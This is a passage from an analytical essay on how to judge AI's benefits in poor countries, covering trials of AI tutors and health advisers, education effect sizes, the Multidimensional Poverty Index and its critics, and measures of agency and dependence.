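Much of the evidence that AI could help patients comes from tests that don't involve patients. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda et al., 2026) compared answers from AI models with answers from local clinicians in Rwanda. The models scored higher on all 11 criteria, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per answer. But answering questions is only part of a health worker's job, and health workers already do some parts of it well. Miller, who tracks AI programmes for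 community health workers in a newsletter, reports that in a real-world trial in Rwanda, health workers' decisions about whom to refer were right 97.9 percent of the time, and the best model came close but did not beat them.

The World Bank states that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its impact on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. This figure comes from the review of 9,762 studies described earlier, and counts only the 17 with causal evidence from frontline care in poor settings. It would exclude a trial that measured deaths in a well-funded Swedish hospital. The shortage of research that can guide a health ministry in a poor country is a real problem, but the other 99.8 percent of articles may include studies that measure effects on patients.

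The 17 studies make up 30 percent of those that tested a frontline tool on real patients in such settings. That share is a fairer measure of how often researchers in poor settings look at results, and it is still low. The search took place in March 2026, so it missed the Penda trial.

Even a study that measures more than accuracy may not measure health. The World Bank reports that in Sierra Leone, a machine-learning system for distributing supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent. At lung health camps in Nigeria, adding AI-read X-rays to questions about symptoms found eight more cases of tuberculosis, at a much higher cost. Medicines and diagnoses are means to health. Estimating the DALYs averted by finding the eight cases would require knowing how many of the patients completed treatment and how many other people they would have infected. Some results do concern health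 itself. For example, according to the World Bank, a chatbot in Mexico that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy can improve mental health at low cost.

### Test scores and years of learning

Researchers in education have an easier task, because a test at the end of a term records something close to what they want to improve. The difficulty is comparing one test with another. Ten extra marks may be a lot on a hard test and very little on an easy one, so researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' marks are spread:

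effect size = difference in average marks ÷ standard deviation of marks

If pupils with a chatbot average 52 marks, those without one average 49, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 standard deviations. If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 58th from the bottom.

Effect sizes are not fully comparable across studies, because they depend on how much pupils' marks vary and on what the test covers. A gain of three marks is an effect size of 0.3 in a school where the standard deviation is 10, but a smaller one in a school where marks vary more. Pupils who practise past tenses for six weeks will probably improve much more on a test of past tenses than on a general English exam.

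Few ministers know what an effect of 0.2 standard deviations means, so researchers often convert effect sizes into years of schooling. David Evans and Fei Yuan (2019) estimated that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain between 0.15 and 0.21 standard deviations in literacy in an ordinary school year. Dividing an effect size by one of these numbers gives "equivalent years of schooling", so an effect of 0.2 equals about a year.

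Learning-adjusted years of schooling start from the amount of time children spend in school and reduce it according to how much they learn:

learning-adjusted years = years in school × (average test score ÷ benchmark score)

In the World Bank's 2020 estimates, a Nigerian child could expect 10.2 years of school. Nigeria's average score on an internationally comparable scale was 309, and the benchmark for advanced achievement was 625. Multiplying the years of school by the ratio of these scores gives about 5 learning-adjusted years (10.2 × 309/625). Researchers apply this measure to a single programme by estimating how long pupils in a very good school system would take to learn as much as the programme taught.

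The two conversions can give very different results, because pupils in a very good system learn far more in a year. Equivalent years also perversely make the same gain look larger where schools are worse. A programme that adds 0.2 standard deviations is worth "four years of schooling" where pupils normally gain 0.05 in a year, but one year where they normally gain 0.2.

### A chatbot after school in Edo State

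*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The researchers offered places to first-year senior secondary pupils, usually about 15 years old, at nine public schools with computer labs. About half volunteered, and the researchers drew lots among them. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher began each session with a prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers, then walked around the room to keep pupils on task.

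Pupils who won a place in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who did not. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the other pupils had had less chance to learn. The effect was about 0.23 on English alone, and 0.21 on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The exam result is the most persuasive, because nobody designed that exam around the programme. San Martin and Sajid (2025) later re-ran the calculations for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure.

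The paper's best-known claim is that the gain equals 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This appears to come from the total score, since 0.31 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.5 and 0.31 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2. The same method gives 1.1 to 1.5 years for the effect on English and 1 to 1.4 years for the effect on the regular exam. In the Nigerian press, Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks* went further, with a headline that suggests pupils had covered two years of the curriculum, when they had practised one subject for up to 18 hours.

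Other uses of the conversion show how unreliable it is. De Simone and colleagues report an effect size of 0.36 for the mathematics tutor in Ghana, which the World Bank calls nearly a year of learning. The conversion therefore gives fewer years for the gain in Ghana than for a smaller gain in Nigeria. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of the Edo programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. At the rate of 0.21 a year, that would be an implausible six to ten years of schooling in one year. The projection assumes that each extra session adds as much as the last. It also relies on comparing pupils who attended often with pupils who attended rarely, and the lottery did not determine attendance. Keener pupils probably came more and would have learned more anyway.

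A gain of 0.21 on an ordinary exam after six weeks is still large, and De Simone and colleagues calculate that $100 buys 3.2 equivalent years of schooling. The figure in learning-adjusted years is at most 0.9, apparently also per $100, but even that would place the programme among the most cost-effective that researchers have tested.

The trial does not show how much of the gain came from AI. Pupils who lost the draw had no extra sessions, so the measured effect includes the effect of 18 hours of supervised English practice. Older software can also do well under similar conditions. In an Indian trial that De Simone and colleagues cite, after-school lessons with adaptive software and no generative AI raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. A ministry choosing between the chatbot and a teacher or workbook would learn more from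 a trial that compared groups using each for the same amount of time.

Every group of pupils in Edo State gained. Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys. Pupils with better earlier marks and pupils from better-off families also gained more than the rest, so the programme may have widened their lead while raising the average.

### Essay feedback in Brazil and other trials

The trial of Letrus, the AI system that comments on pupils' essays in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, avoided some of these problems. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) summarises the working paper by the economists Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva. During the 2019 school year, they assigned 178 public schools with about 19,000 pupils to use Letrus, to use a version that added human graders, or to continue as usual. The state gave laptops to all 178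 schools, so new hardware cannot explain the difference in results. The trial assigned whole schools, so it also did not depend on keen pupils volunteering.

Both versions raised scores on an essay in the style of Brazil's national university entrance exam by 0.094 standard deviations. Adding human graders, the expensive part of the programme, produced no detectable further gain. The effect is much smaller than 0.31, but larger than the median of about 0.05 that Vota reports for programmes aimed at pupils in their last year of school. Ordinary classes in a large state system, writing entrance exam essays, are also a harder test of a programme than volunteers in nine schools.

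The result may not extend to the poorest schools. Espírito Santo chose the 178 schools partly because they were ready for online technology. Of these, 93 percent had broadband, compared with 80 percent across the state, and only one was rural. Vota contrasts the state, which tested Letrus before buying it for every school, with the Gates Foundation, which pledged about $400 million for AI in schools before there were comparable results for the tools it presents as promising.

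The World Bank cites a 2026 synthesis of six randomized studies of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. The average effect of about 30 sessions was 0.12 standard deviations, which the World Bank converts into at least 0.56 years of schooling. Effects varied widely, even within studies. A reading chatbot in China raised word learning by 0.19 standard deviations but did not improve children's understanding of stories (−0.06). In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with a chatbot did no better than other pupils in an exam without it. Whether pupils keep their skills when they lose the tool is a serious question for any such programme.

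The average of the synthesis's 17 estimates is a weak guide to what a poor country should expect. Ten come from the United States, and six of those concern a programme that alternates software with human tutors. Only three come from Ghana and Nigeria, and they are among the four highest. Tutoring may well help more where classes are large and good teachers are scarce. But these three estimates come from small, early studies, and the World Bank warns that published pilots may overstate the effect of a programme at full scale. For now, the evidence that well-supervised AI tutoring can raise test scores in poor countries is encouraging and considerably stronger than the evidence that AI advice to clinicians improves patients' health.

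### How much of a capability these units capture

DALYs and test scores measure the health and learning people end up with rather than the options they had. If a woman refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and dies, her death adds as many DALYs as the death of a woman of the same age who wanted a transfusion and could not get one. Such refusals are rare, so DALYs are still a good measure for a whole district.

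DALYs are less reliable as a measure of what people can do with the health they have. The disability weight for losing the use of one's legs is the same in a city with ramps and accessible buses as in a village with neither, though a person in the city can do far more. An AI route planner that helped wheelchair users in Nairobi get to work would expand their capabilities without averting any DALYs.

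Test scores come closer to capability in one respect, because they measure an ability, such as reading, that a pupil can later choose how to use, or not use at all. But ability is only part of freedom, since a girl who writes excellent English may still have no say in whether she stays in school or takes a job.

The distinction between achievement and freedom matters little for young children, as in the case of vaccinating two-year-olds. Health and basic reading open up most of the choices a child will have as an adult, so achievement now is the best available sign of freedom later. But a programme could raise a seven-year-old's marks by taking up all her time for play, which Nussbaum counts as a capability in its own right.

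The distinction matters more by age 15. Nearly half of the eligible pupils in Edo State did not volunteer for the chatbot sessions. Some may have preferred football, and others may have had to work after school or had no safe way to get home after the sessions. The effect size is calculated without them. An evaluator interested in capabilities would ask these pupils why they stayed away, and might find that a bus home would help them more than a better chatbot.

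Average test scores, like average incomes, can rise without helping those who have least. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text. Counting the children who become able to do so would show whether more of them have this basic skill. This count is no harder to measure than an average, but like a poverty headcount, it misses progress among children who improve but remain below the threshold.

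## The Multidimensional Poverty Index and the dispute over it

Test scores and DALYs each cover one part of life, but a poor family may have an underfed child, no electricity and nobody who finished primary school, all at the same time. The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the UNDP has published since 2010, combines such deprivations into one number. Sabina Alkire, who directs the Oxford research centre behind the index, developed its method with James Foster, one of the three economists who devised the poverty gap formula. By this standard, an AI deployment benefits people when it ends one or more of ten deprivations in poor households.

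### Ten indicators and two cutoffs

The indicators fall under three headings, each with a third of the total weight. In slightly simplified form, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) and Alkire and Selden's *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (2026) define them like this:

| Heading | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any member under 70 whom the survey measured is undernourished | 1/6 |
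| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | any child young enough for class eight or below is out of school | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | its toilet is below a basic standard, or shared | 1/18 |
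| Living standards | Drinking water | it has no improved water source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the floor, roof or walls are not durable | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Assets | it owns at most one item from a list that includes a phone, radio, television, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, explain how to turn such indicators into an index. For the MPI there are five steps:

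1. Check every household against the cutoff for each indicator. It is either deprived or not.
2. Add up the weights of its deprivations. This gives a score between 0 and 1, which applies to everyone in the household.
3. Count people as poor if their score is at least one-third.
4. Change the score of everyone who is not poor to zero.
5. Average the scores across the whole population.

If *cᵢ* is the score of person *i* and *N* is the population, then

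MPI = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ,

where the sum includes only people with a score of one-third or more. The same number is also the product of two simpler ones:

MPI = H × A

Here *H* is the share of people who are poor, and *A*, the intensity, is the average score among the poor. In the 2025 edition, Chad had the highest MPI, at 0.517, and 84.2 percent of its people were poor. Dividing 0.517 by 0.842 gives an intensity of about 61 percent, which means the average poor person in Chad suffered that share of the weighted deprivations.

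The one-third threshold is a compromise between counting people as poor if they have any deprivation and counting them as poor only if they have every one. Alkire and Foster cite a study of India with ten indicators in which the first rule classified 97 percent of people as poor and the second classified 0.1 percent as poor. With a threshold of one-third, a household counts as poor if it has two deprivations in health or education, one of these and three in living standards, or all six in living standards.

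### A worked example

Suppose the Banda family is deprived in nutrition, years of schooling and electricity. Its score is

3/18 + 3/18 + 1/18 = 7/18.

The threshold is 6/18, so the Bandas are poor. If they get electricity, their score falls to 6/18 and they are still poor. If they get enough to eat instead, their score falls to 4/18 and they are no longer poor.

Suppose the Bandas live in a village with three other families of the same size. The Phiris are worse off, with a score of 12/18. The Tembos lack only electricity, clean cooking fuel and a proper toilet, so they score 3/18 and are not poor. The Moyos have no deprivations.

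| Change in the village | Share poor (*H*) | Intensity (*A*) | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 53% | 0.264 |
| The Tembos get electricity | 50% | 53% | 0.264 |
| The Bandas get electricity | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| The Bandas get enough to eat | 25% | 67% | 0.167 |

Nutrition has three times the weight of electricity, but feeding the Bandas lowers the MPI seven times as much as giving them electricity. Once they are fed, they no longer count as poor, so their lack of schooling and electricity drops out of the calculation too. Intensity rises from 53 to 67 percent even though nobody is worse off, because the Phiris are now the only poor family. Giving the Tembos electricity doesn't change the MPI because they were never poor.

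The MPI is fairer to the worst-off than a simple headcount. If the Phiris get electricity, they still count as poor, but the index falls. However, it does not record how deep each deprivation is. A family whose best-educated member left school after five years gets the same score for schooling as one in which nobody ever went to school. Alkire and Foster give versions of the formula that allow for depth, but these need more detailed data on things like housing or water than most surveys collect.

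### What AI deployments would do to the index

Several of the AI deployments with the best trial results would barely affect the MPI. The chatbot in Edo State raised English scores, but the index covers attendance and years of schooling, not learning. The pupils were in senior secondary school, so they had already completed more than six years of schooling, and most were too old to count towards the attendance indicator. A tutor for younger children could lower the index only indirectly, for example by encouraging some of them to stay in school.

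An AI system that prevented children's deaths could lower the MPI considerably, since a death adds 3/18 to a family's score for five years. But a chatbot that saved a woman from pre-eclampsia would not affect the child mortality indicator unless it also saved her baby. Saving the sight of a man with diabetes would not count either.

Better monsoon forecasts could reduce poverty on this measure by improving nutrition, but only if the extra food meant that nobody the survey measured in a household was still undernourished. Software that prevents blackouts would not change the index unless it helped to connect new homes, because a household counts as having electricity however often the power fails.

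Suppose a charity gives a phone to a poor family that owns only a radio, so that the family can use an AI health adviser. The family now owns two items on the assets indicator's list, so its deprivation score falls by 1/18. The score would fall by the same amount if the adviser were useless or nobody ever opened it.

These gaps make the MPI a poor choice as the main outcome of a trial, but it was not meant for evaluating single programmes. The UNDP uses it to compare countries, and Alkire and Foster note that the method can use other indicators, weights and thresholds. An education ministry could add an indicator for households with a ten-year-old who cannot read a simple text, and a tutoring chatbot could then lower the index.

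The existing MPI is more useful for deciding what a place needs. In Lesotho, the districts of Butha-Buthe and Mohale's Hoek have nearly the same MPI, 0.120 and 0.124. But Alkire and Selden show that undernutrition contributes much more to poverty in Butha-Buthe, and lack of schooling much more in Mohale's Hoek. A government with money for one AI service might reasonably start with farming advice in the first district and basic education in the second, after checking that people there lacked advice or teaching.

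### The 2026 rise in poverty

In October 2026 the UNDP reported that 1.2 billion people in 108 countries were poor by this measure, 18.9 percent of their combined population. More than half were children, and over eight in ten lived in rural areas. Sub-Saharan Africa was home to 616 million of these poor people, just over half of the region's population.

The number of people in multidimensional poverty had never risen before in an update of the index. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports an increase of 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis. The share also rose, from the 18.3 percent that Alkire and Selden give for the 2025 edition, although that edition covered 109 countries. By contrast, the World Bank projects that the share of people living on less than $3 a day will fall slightly between 2024 and 2026.

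The increase of 51.5 million in the number of people counted as poor combines new survey results with updated population figures, so it does not measure how many people fell into poverty in a year. Only 13 countries had new surveys. For the other 95, statisticians updated the population figures, which added 15.8 million poor people to the count without any new information about how they live. The remaining 35.7 million reflect changes in poverty rates and population, and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. The UNDP's announcement does not separate these.

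The number of poor people can rise while the share falls. A country of 20 million people with a poverty rate of 50 percent has 10 million poor people. If the population grows to 25 million and the rate falls to 44 percent, it has 11 million. This happened in Angola and Zambia, where the population grew faster than the share fell. In Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan both the share and the number fell, while in Nigeria both rose, reversing some of the progress of the 2010s. Nigeria is so populous that it probably accounts for a good part of the worldwide increase.

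Planning how many clinics to build requires the number of poor people, while judging whether life has become less harsh for the typical Zambian requires the share of the population that is poor. Neither reliably shows the effect of an AI health service, because saving poor people's lives leaves more poor people to count. The child mortality indicator only partly corrects for this, and the index does not include adult deaths.

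Large reductions are possible. Of the 89 countries with data from more than one date, 33 halved their MPI in under 15 years. In Eswatini the share of people who were poor fell from 38.7 to 8.0 percent over 15 years.

### More schooling without less poverty

The MPI and the $3-a-day line can also give different results because schooling does not always raise what families consume. The World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty*, published in October 2026, summarises research using household surveys from 154 economies. Sub-Saharan Africa made gains in education and urbanization comparable to South Asia's, but its extreme poverty fell very little.

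Between 2013 and 2024, extreme poverty in South Asia fell by more than 10 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the share of people with more than primary education. In sub-Saharan Africa, it fell by only slightly more than one point. Education is very unlikely to have caused all of the South Asian decline, since sending one more person in a hundred to secondary school would have to lift more than ten people out of poverty. The World Bank says its figures show associations rather than causes, and suggests looking at whether education has led to productive jobs.

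An AI programme that kept African children in school could therefore reduce poverty as the MPI defines it while hardly changing the number of people below $3 a day. If we value schooling only because it raises incomes, such a programme would have failed so far, but it may have done a great deal of good if we also value being able to read a contract, follow the news or understand a doctor. Those benefits depend on children learning something, which the MPI does not measure. Poor teaching might also be one reason more schooling in Africa has not raised incomes much.

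The World Bank publishes an index that partly bridges this gap. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, by Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes its three dimensions as living on less than $3 a day, education, and access to basic infrastructure. A crop adviser that raised a family's consumption above the line could affect this measure directly. A service that cured illness would affect it only through money or schooling, because the index has no health dimension.

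### Ravallion's case against a single index

Martin Ravallion, the director of the World Bank's research department, criticized the MPI just after it appeared. In *Guest Blog*, a post on an Oxfam website, Ravallion (2010) agreed that poverty is about more than consumption but saw no good reason to add its dimensions together. Ravallion wrote that this meant adding "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price.

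Consumption surveys can use prices as weights. If rice costs twice as much as maize, statisticians count a kilo of rice as two kilos of maize, and economic theory says that under certain conditions this reflects what the two are worth to buyers. No such theory supports the weights in the MPI. A child's death has a weight of 1/6, the same as a dirt floor, cooking over a wood fire and a lack of possessions combined (3 × 1/18). Ravallion thought that many people would reject this equivalence if they noticed it. Policymakers sometimes have to choose between saving lives and improving houses, and he wanted them to do so openly and in light of their own country's problems.

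Ravallion also had practical objections. The method requires every indicator for the same household, so all the data must come from a single survey, even when better data on nutrition or child deaths exist elsewhere. Floors, toilets and household goods also change slowly, so the index would probably miss the effects of a recession or a sudden boom. It would probably also miss the effects of a good harvest that followed an AI forecast.

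In a longer article, *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) criticised indices whose producers can choose the components and weights more or less freely. Journalists report the resulting rankings, few readers examine how they are made, and many probably assume that the index has some scientific status. Ravallion preferred a dashboard, a set of indicators that people read separately, like the speedometer and fuel gauge of a car.

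The article also questioned whether the MPI owes as much to Amartya Sen as its designers suggest. Some MPI indicators, such as owning a radio, concern goods rather than what people can do. Ordinary poverty lines have a similar link to Sen's ideas, since many economists set them at the cost of eating well enough for good health and normal activity. This is a fair point about the MPI's origins, but it doesn't address Sen's objection to a common poverty line.

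### The replies

Alkire (2010) replied the next day on the same website, in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*. She argued that if 30 percent of people are malnourished and 30 percent of children are out of school, a dashboard of separate indicators does not show whether these problems affect the same families.

Alkire and Foster later illustrated this with an example of four people and four possible deprivations. In one society, one person has all four and the others have none, while in another, each person has a different one. A dashboard would show 25 percent of people deprived on each indicator in both societies. But if being poor means having at least two deprivations, one person in four is poor in the first society and nobody is in the second. Alkire separately gave the example of a self-made millionaire who never went to school. The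 millionaire adds to the percentage of uneducated people, but few would call her poor.

Alkire replied that the weights are public and that anyone can recalculate the index with different ones. Some deprivations have no market price, and leaving them out for that reason gives them a weight of zero, which is also a value judgement. Sen saw merit in discussing such weights publicly. Prices can also be disputed, for instance when statisticians estimate the value of a family's housing.

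Alkire and Foster added that economists already accept poverty measures with indefensible trade-offs. The headcount, for example, can fall while the poorest grow poorer, but governments and journalists still use it because it is easy to understand. They also pointed out that measuring a household's total consumption requires a single survey too, because all the data must come from the same household.

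These replies answer some objections better than others. The weights are public, but that doesn't justify them, and small changes to them can change whether a family counts as poor. If each of the ten indicators had a weight of 1/10, the Bandas' three deprivations would give them a score of 0.3. That is below the one-third cutoff, so they would not count as poor even before they got enough food or an electricity connection.

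Such changes may matter less when comparing countries, because places with widespread hunger tend to have bad housing and little schooling too. Alkire and Maria Emma Santos later found that most comparisons between countries stayed the same when they gave one of the three headings half of the total weight. This is reassuring for the UNDP's rankings but much less so for judging an AI deployment, which might affect only one or two indicators. Its effect on the index then depends heavily on their weights.

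There are more careful ways to choose weights. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, review six approaches and argue that weights should be explicit, reflect the trade-offs they create, and respect people's own preferences. Ravallion similarly thought that when dimensions have to be combined, the weights should ideally match the choices that well-informed poor people would make. A charity could ask the villagers whether they would rather have electricity or a better school, although they might disagree with each other, and their answers might depend on how it worded the question.

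Overlapping deprivations are the strongest argument for the MPI, but measuring them does not require a single number. A statistician could report how many families have both an underfed member and a child out of school. But ten indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, so a government would soon want a summary. This is hardly a problem for a trial of one AI deployment, because the researchers can report the deployment's effects on nutrition, attendance and anything else it might plausibly change. Readers who disagree about the weights can still use those results.

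### The United Nations chooses a dashboard

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over how to judge the progress of whole countries. Member states of the United Nations had asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts to propose them. Kaushik Basu, who wrote the paper on functionings and capabilities with López-Calva, co-chaired the group. The United Nations (2026) released the group's recommendations a year later and said that the General Assembly would discuss them.

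*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, ranging from household income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness, greenhouse gas emissions and how safe people feel walking alone after dark. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, so many countries already collect the data. The group mentions AI as a reason to look beyond output, because AI could raise productivity while causing mass unemployment. It calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic".

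The group included the MPI itself among its 31 indicators to show overlapping deprivations, so it did not simply side with Ravallion. This seems a sensible compromise, because the MPI shows overlaps that separate indicators cannot, and the other 30 cover much of what it leaves out. For example, one is the proportion of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. An AI tutor that helped enough children reach that level would improve this figure but leave the MPI unchanged.

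The group accepts that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. It recommends developing a small number of headline figures for that purpose, but its members could not agree on one. They discussed adjusting household income for inequality, then reducing it further where health or the environment is poor. This would require deciding how much income each of these is worth. Equal weights would be simpler, but the group calls them "essentially arbitrary", which is close to what Ravallion said of the MPI.

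A long list of indicators also makes it easy to find good news. Suppose a government introduces an AI service that has no effect on anything, and evaluators test it against all 31 indicators at the usual 5 percent level of significance. If the indicators were independent, the probability of at least one false result would be

1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 80 percent.

About half of these false results would look like improvements. This is another reason to choose the main indicator in advance and to correct for the number of tests, as Burlig and colleagues did.

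In 2010 Alkire wrote that only a lack of data had limited the MPI to three dimensions, and hoped to add others, including violence, isolation and disempowerment. The UN dashboard's 31 indicators cover violence and loneliness, but none directly measures how much control people have over their own lives.

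## Agency and dependence

A family can be well fed, healthy and educated while someone else makes its decisions. If agency is the objective, an AI deployment benefits people when they become better able to set and pursue goals they have reason to value. It harms them if they come to depend on a service they cannot replace, leave or influence.

### Well-being and agency

In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, Sen separated agency from well-being. Well-being concerns how good a person's own life is, while agency concerns her pursuit of whatever she values, including causes that do nothing for her own comfort. In a later book, Sen described a doctor who wants to work in a very poor country but cannot afford to go. If her income rises and she goes, her agency grows, but her well-being probably falls because she now lives in a hot room with bad food and a risk of malaria. Someone who looked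 only at her health and comfort would conclude that the extra money had harmed her.

Suppose a garment worker in Dhaka uses an AI chatbot to learn her rights under labour law, organises her colleagues and loses her job, so her household's consumption falls. She may still think the chatbot helped her do the most worthwhile thing she has ever done.

Sen also distinguished controlling a process from getting the result one would have chosen. If a farmer asks an AI service to find the best buyer for her maize, and it finds the one she would have picked, she gets the result she wanted without doing the work. Handing over the task therefore does not in itself reduce her agency, and it may give her time for things she cares about more. The danger is that the service may later stop producing the results she wants, when she can no longer do the work herself or tell that something is wrong.

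### Measuring agency with surveys

The best-known survey measure of agency in poor countries is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012 by the International Food Policy Research Institute, the American government's aid agency and the Oxford centre behind the MPI. Interviewers question a woman and a man in the same household about farming decisions, assets and credit, control over income, leadership in the community, and use of time. Each of these five areas has a fifth of the weight. As with the MPI, the score is a sum of weighted indicators. A woman counts as empowered if the indicators in which she reaches an adequate level make up at least 80 percent of the total weight.

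The main part of the index is

share of women who are empowered + (share who are not × their average score).

Nine-tenths of the index measures women's empowerment. If 40 percent of women in a district are empowered and the rest have an average score of 0.55, this part is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73. The other tenth compares women's scores with those of the men they live with. If that part is 0.80, the index is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74.

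The index measures motives as well as decisions. One indicator records whether a woman farms as she does because she thinks it is right or because she fears punishment or blame. The index is therefore closer to Sen's idea than a list of her possessions would be.

But it has considerable weaknesses. Control over income has a weight of one-fifth, so a woman with no say over money can count as empowered if she does well in everything else. Husbands and wives often give different answers about who decides. A couple may call a decision joint when the husband announced it and the wife agreed. A widow who makes every decision because she has nobody to help her gets a high score, even though she might prefer to share those decisions. And a woman who has never expected to choose the crops may report that she has all the say she wants, an example of an adaptive preference.

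Long conversations can uncover some of this, but they are expensive. Seema Jayachandran, Monica Biradavolu and Jan Cooper (2023) held in-depth interviews with 209 women in the Indian state of Haryana and scored each woman's agency from the transcript. They then used machine learning to find the five survey questions whose answers best matched those scores. The five questions did as well as the full questionnaire. A shorter survey is cheaper to run, but the method assumes that the researchers scored the interviews correctly.

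None of these questions was designed for AI advice. Suppose a woman starts using an AI crop adviser on her phone and follows every recommendation. She will report that she chooses what to plant, and in a sense she does. To find out whether her agency has grown, an interviewer would have to ask whether she understands the reasons for the advice, whether she ever rejects it, and what she would do without it.

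### Reliance, dependence and domination

People rely on something when they count on it to get things done. An Indian farmer who plants according to forecasts sent by text message relies on them, but she does not depend on them heavily, because she can go back to watching the sky and asking her neighbours if the messages stop. A farmer who has sold his oxen and hires a tractor from the only dealer in the district depends on the dealer, because he could not plough without the dealer's tractor.

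Domination is a relationship between people, or between organisations and people, so a drought can ruin the farmer without dominating him. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave is still unfree because he lives by the master's permission and must stay in his favour. Similarly, the tractor dealer dominates the farmer if he can refuse him on a whim.

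Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Kramer imagined a giant who could easily subdue a village but wants only to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to call the villagers unfree because of him. The objection works well for the giant but less well for a supplier with commercial interests, whose customers may keep quiet about bad service because they cannot do without it. Keeping quiet leaves them worse off even if the supplier never threatens anyone.

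### Three tests of harmful dependence

Most dependence is harmless, so an evaluator needs a way to pick out the kind that is not. Three tests help.

**What do users lose if the service stops?** Losing any useful service hurts users, but the harm is much greater if they end up worse off than if the service had never existed. This can happen when they have forgotten a skill, closed a clinic or dismissed the people who used to do the work.

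Whether users can leave an AI provider depends on whether there is another supplier and how difficult or expensive it is to switch. The World Bank points out that switching is hard for businesses that have built their procedures around one AI provider and for people whose records are on one platform. Public systems can make leaving easier. India's government provides a payment system that any private company can build on, and that system carried about 70 percent of the country's digital payments by volume in 2023–24. A customer who dislikes one payment app can therefore switch to another and still pay the same shops.

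Users might influence an AI company through complaints, courts, elections, regulators or part-ownership. A single user usually has very little influence. Even threatening to withhold her personal data gives her little leverage, because the company can predict her behaviour almost as well from other people's data, so users have to bargain together. Small projects in India and Kenya are testing cooperatives in which gig workers and others pool their data, but there is little evidence yet on whether these work at scale.

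The last two tests correspond to what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice, and either can make up for a lack of the other. People who cannot leave their water company can still vote for a council that regulates it. A service that fails all three tests gives its supplier the kind of power that worried Pettit.

### Turkish pupils with and without AI

The best-known trial of what happens when AI help ends took place at a large secondary school in Türkiye in late 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of mathematics help, both running on GPT-4, with nearly a thousand pupils. One was an ordinary chatbot. The researchers instructed the other to give hints and withhold the answer, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

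The researchers assigned about fifty classes to the ordinary chatbot, the hint-giving one, or textbooks and notes alone. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one from the practice. Both parts counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives results that imply these average scores, after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades:

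| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the textbook group in practice and 17 percent worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving chatbot did 127 percent better in practice but no better in the exam.

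When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But its logic errors, by far the most common kind, did not make pupils clearly worse at the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think scores were lower mainly because pupils relied on the chatbot instead of working out the problems themselves. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" If this explanation is right, more accurate models won't solve the problem and could make copying more tempting.

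Pupils did not notice the effect. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving one thought it had significantly improved their exam results. This matters for agency because people can't guard against a dependence they don't know they have.

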